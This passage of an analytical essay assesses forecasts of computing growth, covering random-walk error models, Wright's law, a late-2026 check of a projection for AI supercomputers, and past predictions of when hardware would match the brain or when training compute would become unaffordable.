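Her forecast can miss because she has the drift wrong. If the shocks are independent, the average of m of them has a variance of K²/m. She multiplies the error in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this part contributes K²τ²/m. She will also miss because τ new shocks arrive after she has made the forecast. Each has a variance of K², so together they contribute K²τ. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two contributions add up:

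variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

New shocks and misjudged drift contribute equally to the error when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. At shorter horizons the shocks contribute more, and the typical error in the logarithm grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. At much longer horizons the misjudged drift dominates, and the error grows in proportion to the horizon.

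For transistor prices, the data of Farmer and Lafond give a μ of −0.50 a year and a K of 0.24, which means that prices fell about 40% in an average year and a typical shock moved them about 27% off that trend. If a forecaster has ten years of data (m = 10) and forecasts ten years ahead, the variance is 0.24² × (10 + 100/10) = 1.15. The standard deviation is 1.07, and since y is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of e^1.07, or 2.9. The central forecast is that transistors become 148 times cheaper, and one standard deviation either way gives a range from 51 to 433 times.

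| Years ahead | Central forecast: times cheaper | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 12 | factor of 1.9 | factor of 2.4 |
| 10 | 148 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 4.2 |
| 20 | 22,000 | factor of 6.4 | factor of 12 |

The last column accounts for the tendency of good years to follow good years, which makes shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. Farmer and Lafond added this after testing the simple formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which meant making forecasts from each past year with only the six years of data up to that point, then comparing them with what followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks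 would produce. Adding a correlation parameter of 0.63 made the model fit the data.

That value may reflect something besides correlation. When Farmer and Lafond estimated the parameter from the price series themselves, the average was only about 0.25. They think it probably varies between technologies and that a single value is therefore wrong, but most of their series are too short to tell. The test was also somewhat lenient. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster in the middle of that record could not have known which ones to drop.

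Dividing the error in the logarithm by the drift converts it to years. For transistors at a ten-year horizon, the error is about two years with independent shocks and three with correlated ones. Farmer and Lafond found that K rises almost in proportion to the speed of improvement, so this error is not much smaller for faster-moving technologies, although faster improvement does give more precise dates when the uncertainty is in the target.

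Their data are unit costs, and they have no K for the size of AI machines. As a rough guess, a technology that improves as fast as the leading AI machines have grown would have a K of about 0.7 on their fitted line. With six years of data and a horizon of a little over five years, the typical error would then be about ninefold in either direction. By contrast, Pilz and colleagues' regression gave a range of 2.4-fold to 2.7-fold a year for the growth rate. The two ends of that range lead to forecasts for June 2030 that differ by less than a factor of two. The range reflects how well a line fits the past, and it is much too narrow to serve as a range for 2030.

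### Time or cumulative production

The forecasts so far are based only on time. An older idea, from Theodore Wright's 1936 work on aircraft, is that costs fall because manufacturers learn by producing. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the unit cost by the same percentage. The choice matters if investment might stop, because under a time trend chips keep getting cheaper even if sales collapse, while under Wright's law their cost almost stops falling.

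In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Wright's law, extrapolation by time and four other formulas using cost data for 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, then scored its forecasts by the difference between the logarithms of predicted and actual cost. Wright's law did best, but extrapolation by time was nearly as accurate. The gap appeared mainly at long horizons, and even there it was of borderline statistical significance. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

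Devendra Sahal had proposed an explanation for the near-tie decades earlier. If cost falls exponentially at a rate a and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponents they measured for Wright's law were close to a/g. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

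So the choice of law hardly matters for a forecast that assumes production will keep growing. The tests provide little evidence about the case in which the laws disagree, because annual production rarely fell much in the data. The technology being forecast matters far more. Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

### When the trend itself changes

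Random shocks partly cancel out over the years, but a change in the growth rate adds error in the same direction every year. If the true yearly change in the logarithm drops by d, the forecast logarithm will be too high by d × τ after τ years, even without any noise.

The combined speed of the TOP500, for example, grew 1.84-fold a year until 2013 and 1.40-fold a year after that. A forecaster who extended the old rate from June 2013 would have predicted about 800 exaflop/s for November 2026, some 40 times the actual figure. With 20 years of data, random shocks alone would typically produce an error that large only if K were almost 0.8. A normal year would then depart from the trend by more than a factor of two, but the curve that forecasters saw in 2013 was much smoother than that.

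Using more years of data reduces the error from noise but can increase the error from a break in the trend. If the trend changed three years ago, a 20-year average will be slow to reflect it, while a five-year average will adjust sooner but be noisier. Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows, up to the 16 years they could properly test, gave smaller errors, as one would expect if drifts are mostly stable. They acknowledge several clear breaks in their data but consider them neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

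This is reasonable as a claim about the average of 53 technologies, but it is less reassuring for a series that depends on one fast-growing factor, as the size of AI machines depends on spending. Farmer and Lafond's history of coal power shows how looking at the parts can help. The cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of the electricity, and the price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years. Even if construction became cheap again, the total cost could not fall below the cost of fuel, and a trend line fitted to past electricity prices would not show where that limit is.

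### The projection for 2030, checked in November 2026

Pilz and colleagues based their 2030 projection on one machine, Colossus, which needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, and multiplied its figures by their yearly growth rates. For June 2030, this gives a machine with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. Its chips would have the computing power of 20 million H100s, and its building would add about $90 billion to the cost. They call the method simplistic and its results rough, and they round heavily. The 9 gigawatts fit the 13-month doubling time they give in one place, but the 12-month doubling time they give elsewhere would lead to more than 11 gigawatts.

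The same rates give about 920,000 H100-equivalents and 950 megawatts for November 2026, 20 months into the 63-month period. In July, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents that November, about 20% above the projection. The last observed record in its June data, 760,000 in May, was also about 20% above the projection for that month.

The units differ slightly because the projection uses 16-bit speeds and Epoch AI's records use 8-bit speeds. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the two counts agree only for chips with the same ratio. At the projected rates, the 920,000 H100 equivalents would be about 440,000 newer chips.

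For power, the difference in definition is larger. The 300 megawatts for Colossus include cooling and losses in power conversion, while the 1,037 megawatts recorded for New Carlisle cover only IT power. For companies such as Amazon, Epoch AI usually adds 20% to IT power to estimate the whole facility's peak. This adjustment brings New Carlisle to about 1,240 megawatts, which is 30% above the projection instead of 9%. The projection and the adjusted figure are both capacities. Average consumption is typically only 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so comparing the forecast with metered electricity use would wrongly make it look too high.

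The projected cost for November 2026, about $20 billion, has no comparable check because owners seldom disclose what they pay. Pilz and colleagues expect their cost estimates to be off by up to a factor of three.

An error of 20–30% after 20 months is small, and growth was faster than projected. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. In June 2024, the leading machine in the same dataset was a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s. Nine months later, Colossus was eight times as large. If Pilz and colleagues had applied their growth rate to the Meta cluster, they would have projected about 225,000 H100-equivalents for November 2026, a fifth of the apparent record. Their projection did well partly because they made it just after a jump that turned out to be permanent, as shocks are in a random walk.

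The measured error also depends on the date of the check, because the record rises in steps while the projection rises smoothly. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, when the projection stood at about 680,000, so the record would have been 60% above the projection. If no site surpassed Colossus 2 until September 2027, the record would by then be 45% below the projection, even with no change in the long-run trend.

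The check also cannot yet distinguish between rival growth rates. Epoch AI's own line, which rises 3.3-fold a year, gives roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents for November 2026. The apparent record lies between the two forecasts and is compatible with either. By June 2030, Epoch AI's steeper line would reach about 100 million, five times the projection.

Construction plans offer a check on the forecast for 2028. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power when it is finished in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling. The projection for June 2028 is between 2.4 and 2.9 gigawatts before rounding, depending on which of the two doubling times one uses. If Microsoft builds the site on schedule, the power forecast will still be on track two years before its end date, but meeting it will then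 require a site more than three times as large by June 2030.

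## Forecasts of when hardware would match the brain

Pilz and colleagues could define their 2030 target exactly, as a multiple of an existing machine. Anyone who forecasts when hardware will match the human brain must also estimate the target, and since 1976 the estimates have ranged from about 10¹² to 10²⁵ operations per second. Most of the predicted dates for the fastest supercomputers were still roughly right, while those for cheap hardware have a mixed record. Human-level AI had not been developed by the time those supercomputers were built.

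### Two estimates of the brain's speed

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he could compare it with software he knew. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

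That comes to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. Moravec acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure depends on programmers finding efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at once without imitating each one.

Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ ops (2.5 × 10¹⁷ before rounding) assumes no such shortcut, since it counts every signal that crosses a synapse. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. For his lower estimate he used Moravec's 10¹⁴, which is smaller by a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings.

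Moravec's method works only if the retina is typical of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), a published exchange about the article, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. He counted the signals between small columns of cortical neurons and got 10¹⁶ ops, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also argued that Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes, and that this would raise the estimate by a factor of ten to a hundred. But by Sandberg's numbers, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so the change would lower the estimate by that factor. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can build two small neurons with the same resources as one large one. He conceded that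 the retina might compute either more or less densely than the rest of the brain.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 × 10¹² ops, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, in which case the figures agree. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and with a different guess the match would have supported a much larger or smaller estimate of the brain's computing power equally well.

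### Moravec's dates

Moravec's first forecast had a lower target and a much earlier date. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, written while he was a student at Stanford, Moravec (1976) assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off once a millisecond. By this measure the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), a short history of his forecasts, converts this first estimate to about 10¹² ops.

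Moravec estimated in 1976 that $1,000 would buy a small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, and that a million of these would match the brain. He expected computing to become 100 times cheaper in the next five years and ten times cheaper in the five after that, so $1 million would buy human-equivalent hardware in 1986. He still estimated a ten-year wait in a revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978).

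The hardware arrived at that price between 1999 and 2004. In 1999, by the figures in Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a $1,600 Apple laptop ran at a little over 500 MIPS, so $1 million worth of them would have provided about 3 × 10¹¹ ops. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10¹³ ops. Moravec's expectation of a thousandfold improvement within ten years was plausible, since yearly doubling produced one in the 1990s. His larger mistake was the starting point. In 1976, he thought that $1,000 nearly bought 1 MIPS, which is slightly more than a PDP-10 provided, but by his later account 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990.

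In the mid-1980s Moravec switched to basing his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina. He scaled it up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. *The Universal Robot* equated this with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, which were among the fastest machines of the time. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a supercomputer this fast to cost $10 million before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Virginia Tech's machine met the first prediction years early. When he later scaled by volume instead, his estimate rose to 10¹⁴. It rose a hundredfold between 1976 and 1998, which offsets nearly seven years of progress even if computers double in speed every year.

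In 1998 Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough to match it. That was correct. But he didn't expect anyone to use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, because millions of people could be hired for less. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once they cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

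Moravec's forecast can be roughly checked against Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion for a 16-bit peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that price, $1,000 bought about 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in March 2025. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) converts Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions a second to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had measured. On that basis, his target had just about been met. Without the conversion, the price still had to fall by a factor of 3.5, which would take until 2029 if computing per dollar keeps growing 1.35-fold a year. Both dates fit his forecast of the 2020s. Using prices for home graphics cards, which cost less per operation than data-center hardware, would give an earlier date, and counting 64-bit operations would give a later one.

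Moravec later pushed back his forecast. Grace reports that by 2009 he had lengthened the remaining wait to 20 or 30 years, apparently because costs had stopped falling so fast. But he had made the change by 1999, when *Rise of the Robots* gave "30 or 40 years" for closing a millionfold gap and predicted human-level robots by 2040. Scientific American's 2008 update of the article shortened the wait to 20 or 30 years and kept the 2040 prediction. Nine years had passed, so the roughly ten-year reduction barely changed the forecast date.

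The sentence about costs that Grace quotes was also in the 1999 version, and it describes how robots' computers stopped getting cheaper and smaller after 1990 and became faster instead. It is therefore poor evidence that Moravec saw a slowdown in computing per dollar. However, the laptops he used as examples do suggest one. The laptop in the 1999 article provided 500 MIPS for $1,600, and the one in the 2008 article provided 10,000 MIPS for $1,099. That is a 29-fold improvement in nine years, or a doubling every 22 months, compared with every 12 months in the 1990s.

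### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom's forecast is easier to check because he gave a starting speed, two doubling times and two targets. Applying the formula for the waiting time to 1.5 × 10¹² ops in December 1997 gives these dates:

| Target (ops) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's stated dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | January 2004 | January 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
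| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | December 2013 | December 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | April 2015 | December 2023 | none |

Three of his four dates are one to two years later than his assumptions imply. For the upper target, he may have used the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which gives almost exactly the dates he stated. Rounding does not explain the extra year in the lower range.

The differences don't affect the result much. In October 2005, Bostrom added a postscript reporting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, passing Moravec's estimate. From December 1997 to that date, the fastest machine's speed had doubled every 12.6 months, close to the faster of his two rates. Growth then slowed. In June 2018, Summit became the first machine on the TOP500 to exceed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, although China's Sunway TaihuLight had come within 7% of that speed in 2016. Summit's date implies an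 average doubling time of 15 months since 1997, and it falls within both the range Bostrom stated and the slightly earlier one from his arithmetic. Fugaku reached the unrounded target in 2020, which was also in time.

His postscripts show that announced machines predicted progress less reliably than the trend did. In August 2000 he wrote that progress seemed somewhat faster than expected, because IBM planned to build a Blue Gene machine capable of over 10¹⁵ operations per second by around 2005. Blue Gene/L ran at a quarter of that speed in October 2005, and Roadrunner became the first petaflop/s machine on the TOP500 in 2008.

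By 2005, estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain were also changing. Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, planned to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in much more detail than Bostrom had assumed, on a computer with 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops, some 200 times his original upper estimate. Scaling the project's figures directly to 10¹¹ neurons gives a number about ten times higher than that. Such a simulation would show how much computing is enough to match the brain, but the minimum needed could be far lower.

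### Kurzweil, and the emulation estimates of 2008

The inventor Ray Kurzweil mainly forecast when hardware matching the brain would cost $1,000. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he repeated the figure and said the hardware was about twenty years away. By 2005 he thought 10¹⁶ was enough. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he told Forbes that semiconductor industry projections implied a price of $1,000 by around 2020. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, gives 2023 instead. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview with the management writer Tom Peters, he also expected a supercomputer with the brain's capacity by the end of the decade.

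If the target is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the supercomputer Kurzweil forecast arrived about a year late, when Japan's K computer reached that speed in November 2011. His price forecast failed. At Colossus's prices, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost about $350,000 in 2025, and at the recent rate of improvement it would cost $1,000 in about 2045. Hardware ten times cheaper than Colossus would still have cost 35 times the $1,000 he forecast. Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate. In his appendix, the price of hardware that matches a brain falls from $1,000 in 2023 to one cent in 2037, which requires computing per dollar to double every ten months, but it has doubled about every 28 months since 2010.

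Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on whole brain emulation asked what it would take to copy a brain in software, neuron by neuron or in finer detail. The answer depends on how much of the biology matters. As Grace summarizes the report, participants in their workshop found three levels of detail most plausible, and the hardware requirements differ by a factor of ten million:

| Level of simulation | FLOP/s | $1 million buys it, ordinary computers | $1 million buys it, supercomputers |
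|---|---|---|---|
| Network of simplified neurons that fire pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Cells' chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

The gaps between these dates imply that computing per dollar doubles about every 23 months for ordinary computers and every 13 months for supercomputers. The 2019 date was much too early. In 2025, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in Colossus still cost about $35 million, even at 16-bit precision. At the recent rate, the price would fall to $1 million around 2037, much closer to the forecast for ordinary computers. No single site had enough computing for the two more detailed levels by late 2026. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, has a 16-bit peak of roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a tenth of what the electrical simulation needs.

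Grace used the same three levels to estimate when a simulated brain would cost less than a person who earns $100 an hour. She assumed that computing becomes ten times cheaper every four years and got 2027, 2043 and 2055. If computing per dollar instead grows 35% a year, a tenfold improvement takes nearly eight years, and her dates become roughly 2038, 2069 and 2092.

### How the forecasts scored

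The table below lists the forecasts whose dates have passed or that can be checked against current prices. An asterisk marks a doubling time calculated from the forecaster's own dates. "Not yet" means the forecast had not been met at Colossus's prices in March 2025.

| Forecast | Starting point | Doubling time | Target | Forecast date | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | $1,000 computer, just under 10⁶ ops | 12 months* | 10¹² ops for $1 million | 1986 | 1999–2004 |
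| Moravec, 1988 | Cray 2, 10⁹ ops | about 20 months* | 10¹³ ops for $10 million | before 2010 | by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Fastest machines, a few times 10¹² ops | 18 months or less* | 10¹⁴ ops | by 2008 | 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Personal computer, about 10⁸ ops | 14–20 months* | 10¹⁴ ops for $1,000 | 2020s | 2025–2029 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Fastest machine, 1.5 × 10¹² ops | 12 or 18 months | 10¹⁴ ops | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
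| Bostrom, 1997 | Same | 12 or 18 months | 10¹⁷ ops | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Price trend since 1900 | Shortening | 2 × 10¹⁶ ops for $1,000 | about 2020 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Blue Gene/L, 10¹⁴ ops | 9 months* | 10¹⁶ ops | by 2010 | 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Price trend since 1900 | Shortening | 10¹⁶ ops for $1,000 | 2020 or 2023 | Not yet |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Prices of supercomputers | 13 months* | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million | 2019 | Not yet |
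| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Prices of ordinary computers | 23 months* | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million | 2042 | Not yet |

The forecasts for the fastest machine were all correct or nearly so. Among the forecasts based on price, those that assumed computing per dollar would double about every year or faster gave dates that were too early, while those that assumed slower growth came true or are still plausible. Computing per dollar did double yearly in the 1990s, but that was unusually fast, and some forecasters assumed the rate was normal or would keep rising.

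Forecasts for the fastest machine had more room for a slowdown because its speed had grown quickly early on. Counting AI machines, that speed has still more than doubled every two years on average since growth slowed in 2013, but on the TOP500 list it has not. Even so, LineShine's TOP500 speed in November 2026 implies an average doubling time of 17 months since December 1997, just inside Bostrom's range.

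### What extra money bought

Bostrom did not trust Moore's law as a guide beyond 2012. For later years, he thought forecasters would have to study what is physically feasible, which can show at best what people could build, not when they will build it. He also expected the silicon technology of the time to reach its limits in about 2007, though he listed several possible successors.

On spending, he pointed to a 3-teraops machine that the US government had ordered for $94 million. It would be twice as fast as the best existing computer, essentially because it would have more chips. At such prices, he argued, even massive extra funding would yield only a very modest gain in the short term. Ten times the budget would buy at most ten times the computing power, or 3.3 doublings. The trend would produce the same increase in three to five years anyway, so the extra money would bring a forecast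 date forward by no more than that.

For two decades nobody tested the claim on a large scale. The $94 million machine would cost roughly $190 million in 2025 dollars, and Summit cost about $200 million, so the leading machine had become some 40,000 times faster for about the same money. This also means Bostrom's date for 10¹⁷ ops held under the definition he came to prefer in 2000, which is the computing power that a fixed sum of about $100 million buys.

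Spending then rose sharply. Colossus cost about 35 times as much as Summit, which is five doublings, or five to eight years of progress at Bostrom's rates. That is large compared with the errors in his forecast. He had foreseen the opposite risk, that chip makers' research budgets would level out and slow progress. He was right about what extra money could do in a year or two, but a 25-year forecast also depends on whether somebody will decide to spend far more.

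### Whose computer counts

The fastest computer reached 10¹⁴ ops in 2005 and a $1,000 computer about twenty years later, so the date when the hardware arrived depends on which machine counts. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in March 1998. Moravec had attributed AI's slow progress to researchers' computers, which stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Hanson asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher. If it depends on the typical computer, he argued, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the largest, Moravec needed to show how powerful that was, and Hanson thought some AI researchers had used much larger machines before 1990.

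Moravec answered that AI never had the money for real supercomputers and that the cheaper substitutes were disappointing. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, equal to two of his desktop workstations.

He then sketched a model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs as much as their salary, and the price of computing halves every year. Each researcher's computer reaches 10⁸ MIPS in year 20. If funders keep only 125 researchers and divide the same computing budget among them, they reach that level in year 17, and ten researchers would reach it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck.

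Hanson replied that the model lacked the essential part, a function relating the rate of discoveries to the number of researchers and the amount of computing power. Without it, nobody can calculate the best plan. He noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

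Moravec's $1,000 threshold is hard to defend even on his own economic reasoning. Grace calculated that a $1,000 computer equivalent to a brain, used 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost 16 cents an hour, several hundred times less than it could earn. She thought a computer able to replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million. By her prices, hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power already cost only $3 an hour in 2015.

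Bostrom allowed for the problem by adding up to ten years before AI researchers would have machines as fast as the best supercomputers. By 2018 this delay no longer applied to his lower target, because each of Summit's V100 chips had a 16-bit peak above 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The largest machines have since gone to AI companies, whereas in 1998 most supercomputers belonged to laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or broke codes. Hanson's distinction therefore matters less for recent forecasts than for those of the 1990s. It still affects what one can conclude from supercomputers passing 10¹⁴ FLOP/s uneventfully in 2005, because hardly any AI researchers could experiment on Blue Gene/L.

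### Why the hardware dates did not date human-level AI

When Bostrom reported that Blue Gene/L had passed the lower estimate, he added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had never claimed that hardware alone would be enough. He expected the software to come from neuroscience, and his "wild guess" was that researchers would know the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years, or around 2012. This date had much weaker support than the hardware dates because he had no measured trend to extend. In 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

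Kurzweil drew the same distinction. He considered the hardware date widely accepted and the software controversial, and told Peters that without software the machines would just be very fast calculators. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted in 2005 that a machine would be able to pass as human in conversation in 2029, several years after his hardware date.

People have disagreed about hardware's importance since the first forecasts. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, replied to the 1976 essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that existing computers could reach human-level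 intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He thought AI needed new ideas, so hardware trends could not predict when those ideas would come.

Hanson's second, similar objection concerned Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, which were chess, vision, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited them, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much their programs knew. If they were right, Moravec's examples provide little evidence about the rest of AI. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 10¹⁴ ops, but maintained that computing set the pace under the conditions of the time.

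The record fits Moravec's weaker claim better than a strict connection between hardware and intelligence. Developers have increased the training compute of notable models about fourfold a year, which suggests that computing power matters. But neither Blue Gene/L nor Summit, which was a thousand times faster than the lower estimate, brought human-level AI. Grace pointed out that if people were sure they had passed human-level hardware without incident, they could rule out that hardware is overwhelmingly important. They can't be sure, because on the most detailed emulation estimate even the largest machines of 2026 are thousands of times too slow.

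All these estimates also concern the speed needed to run a finished mind, but producing one may take much more computing. Moravec expected factories to train robots' programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into each robot. Later forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra in her 2020 model, have mainly estimated the computing needed for training.

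## Forecasts of the computing used to train one AI model

The best-known forecast of training compute appeared in 2018, when the largest training runs had been growing more than tenfold a year. By 2025 the largest known run was at least a thousand times smaller than that trend implied, but about 3,000 times larger than the largest run of 2017. That is growth of 2.8-fold a year, while the computing power of the fastest machine on the TOP500 grew 1.94-fold a year in the two decades when it grew fastest.

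### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez collected 15 AI systems for OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They chose systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of computing for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate how much. The series starts with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made deep learning popular in 2012, and ends with the Go programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero of 2017. They counted the computing used to train each model because they expected it to track the power of the best models more closely than chip speed or data center capacity would.

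OpenAI estimated the computing used to train a model in two ways. The first method counts the arithmetic. AlexNet's developers showed it 1.2 million images 90 times, and each showing took about 0.75 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition. Doubling that to count both operations, and tripling it because training involves both classifying an image and learning from it, which takes about twice as much work again, gives roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second method starts from the hardware. AlexNet ran for five or six days on two graphics chips with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, and if the chips achieved a third of that, the total is 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two methods agree less well for some later systems, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough for a series covering such a wide range, because a threefold error at one end would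 change the doubling time by about a tenth.

AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, and the line of best fit showed computing doubling every 3.4 months. (The first version of the post gave 3.5 months, the figure AI Impacts quoted at the time.) In an addendum that included systems from 1959 onward, computing doubled about every two years before 2012, close to Moore's law.

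OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, and less to better chips. It believed that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so it saw room for "several more years" of growth. It also wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last. OpenAI's Greg Brockman made a bolder forecast to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that the company expected five more years of this growth from proven hardware technology.

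### When the trend would become unaffordable

Two months later, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford this growth. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Training compute was growing tenfold a year, while computing became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so he estimated that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He supposed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one run, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Companies would then reach their limit after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government after five or six. Special hardware that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add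 three or four years, for a maximum of about ten.

In his formula, he mistakenly subtracts the yearly price improvement from the number of years a tenfold increase takes (0.97) instead of from the number of tenfold increases in a year. Correcting this moves the deadlines three to six months earlier, which slightly strengthens his case.

Carey also estimated when the trend would reach certain milestones. If simulating a brain takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the estimates he used, then simulating one for the first eighteen years of life takes about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He expected the trend to reach that amount within 3.5 years. Under Moravec's much lower estimate of the brain's speed, AlphaGo Zero had already passed the eighteen-year milestone. Repeating the evolution of nervous systems would remain out of reach for decades. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took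 about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the largest runs came close to Carey's median milestone seven years after his forecast. That milestone depended on a large assumption, that the algorithm would learn as efficiently as a person does.

In *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with rental prices. At Google's rates, a petaflop/s of computing for one day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, cost about $450. The largest run on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. In May 2023, the cost would have matched that of the search for the Higgs boson, $13 billion, and in June 2026 it would have exceeded US GDP. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would exceed US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

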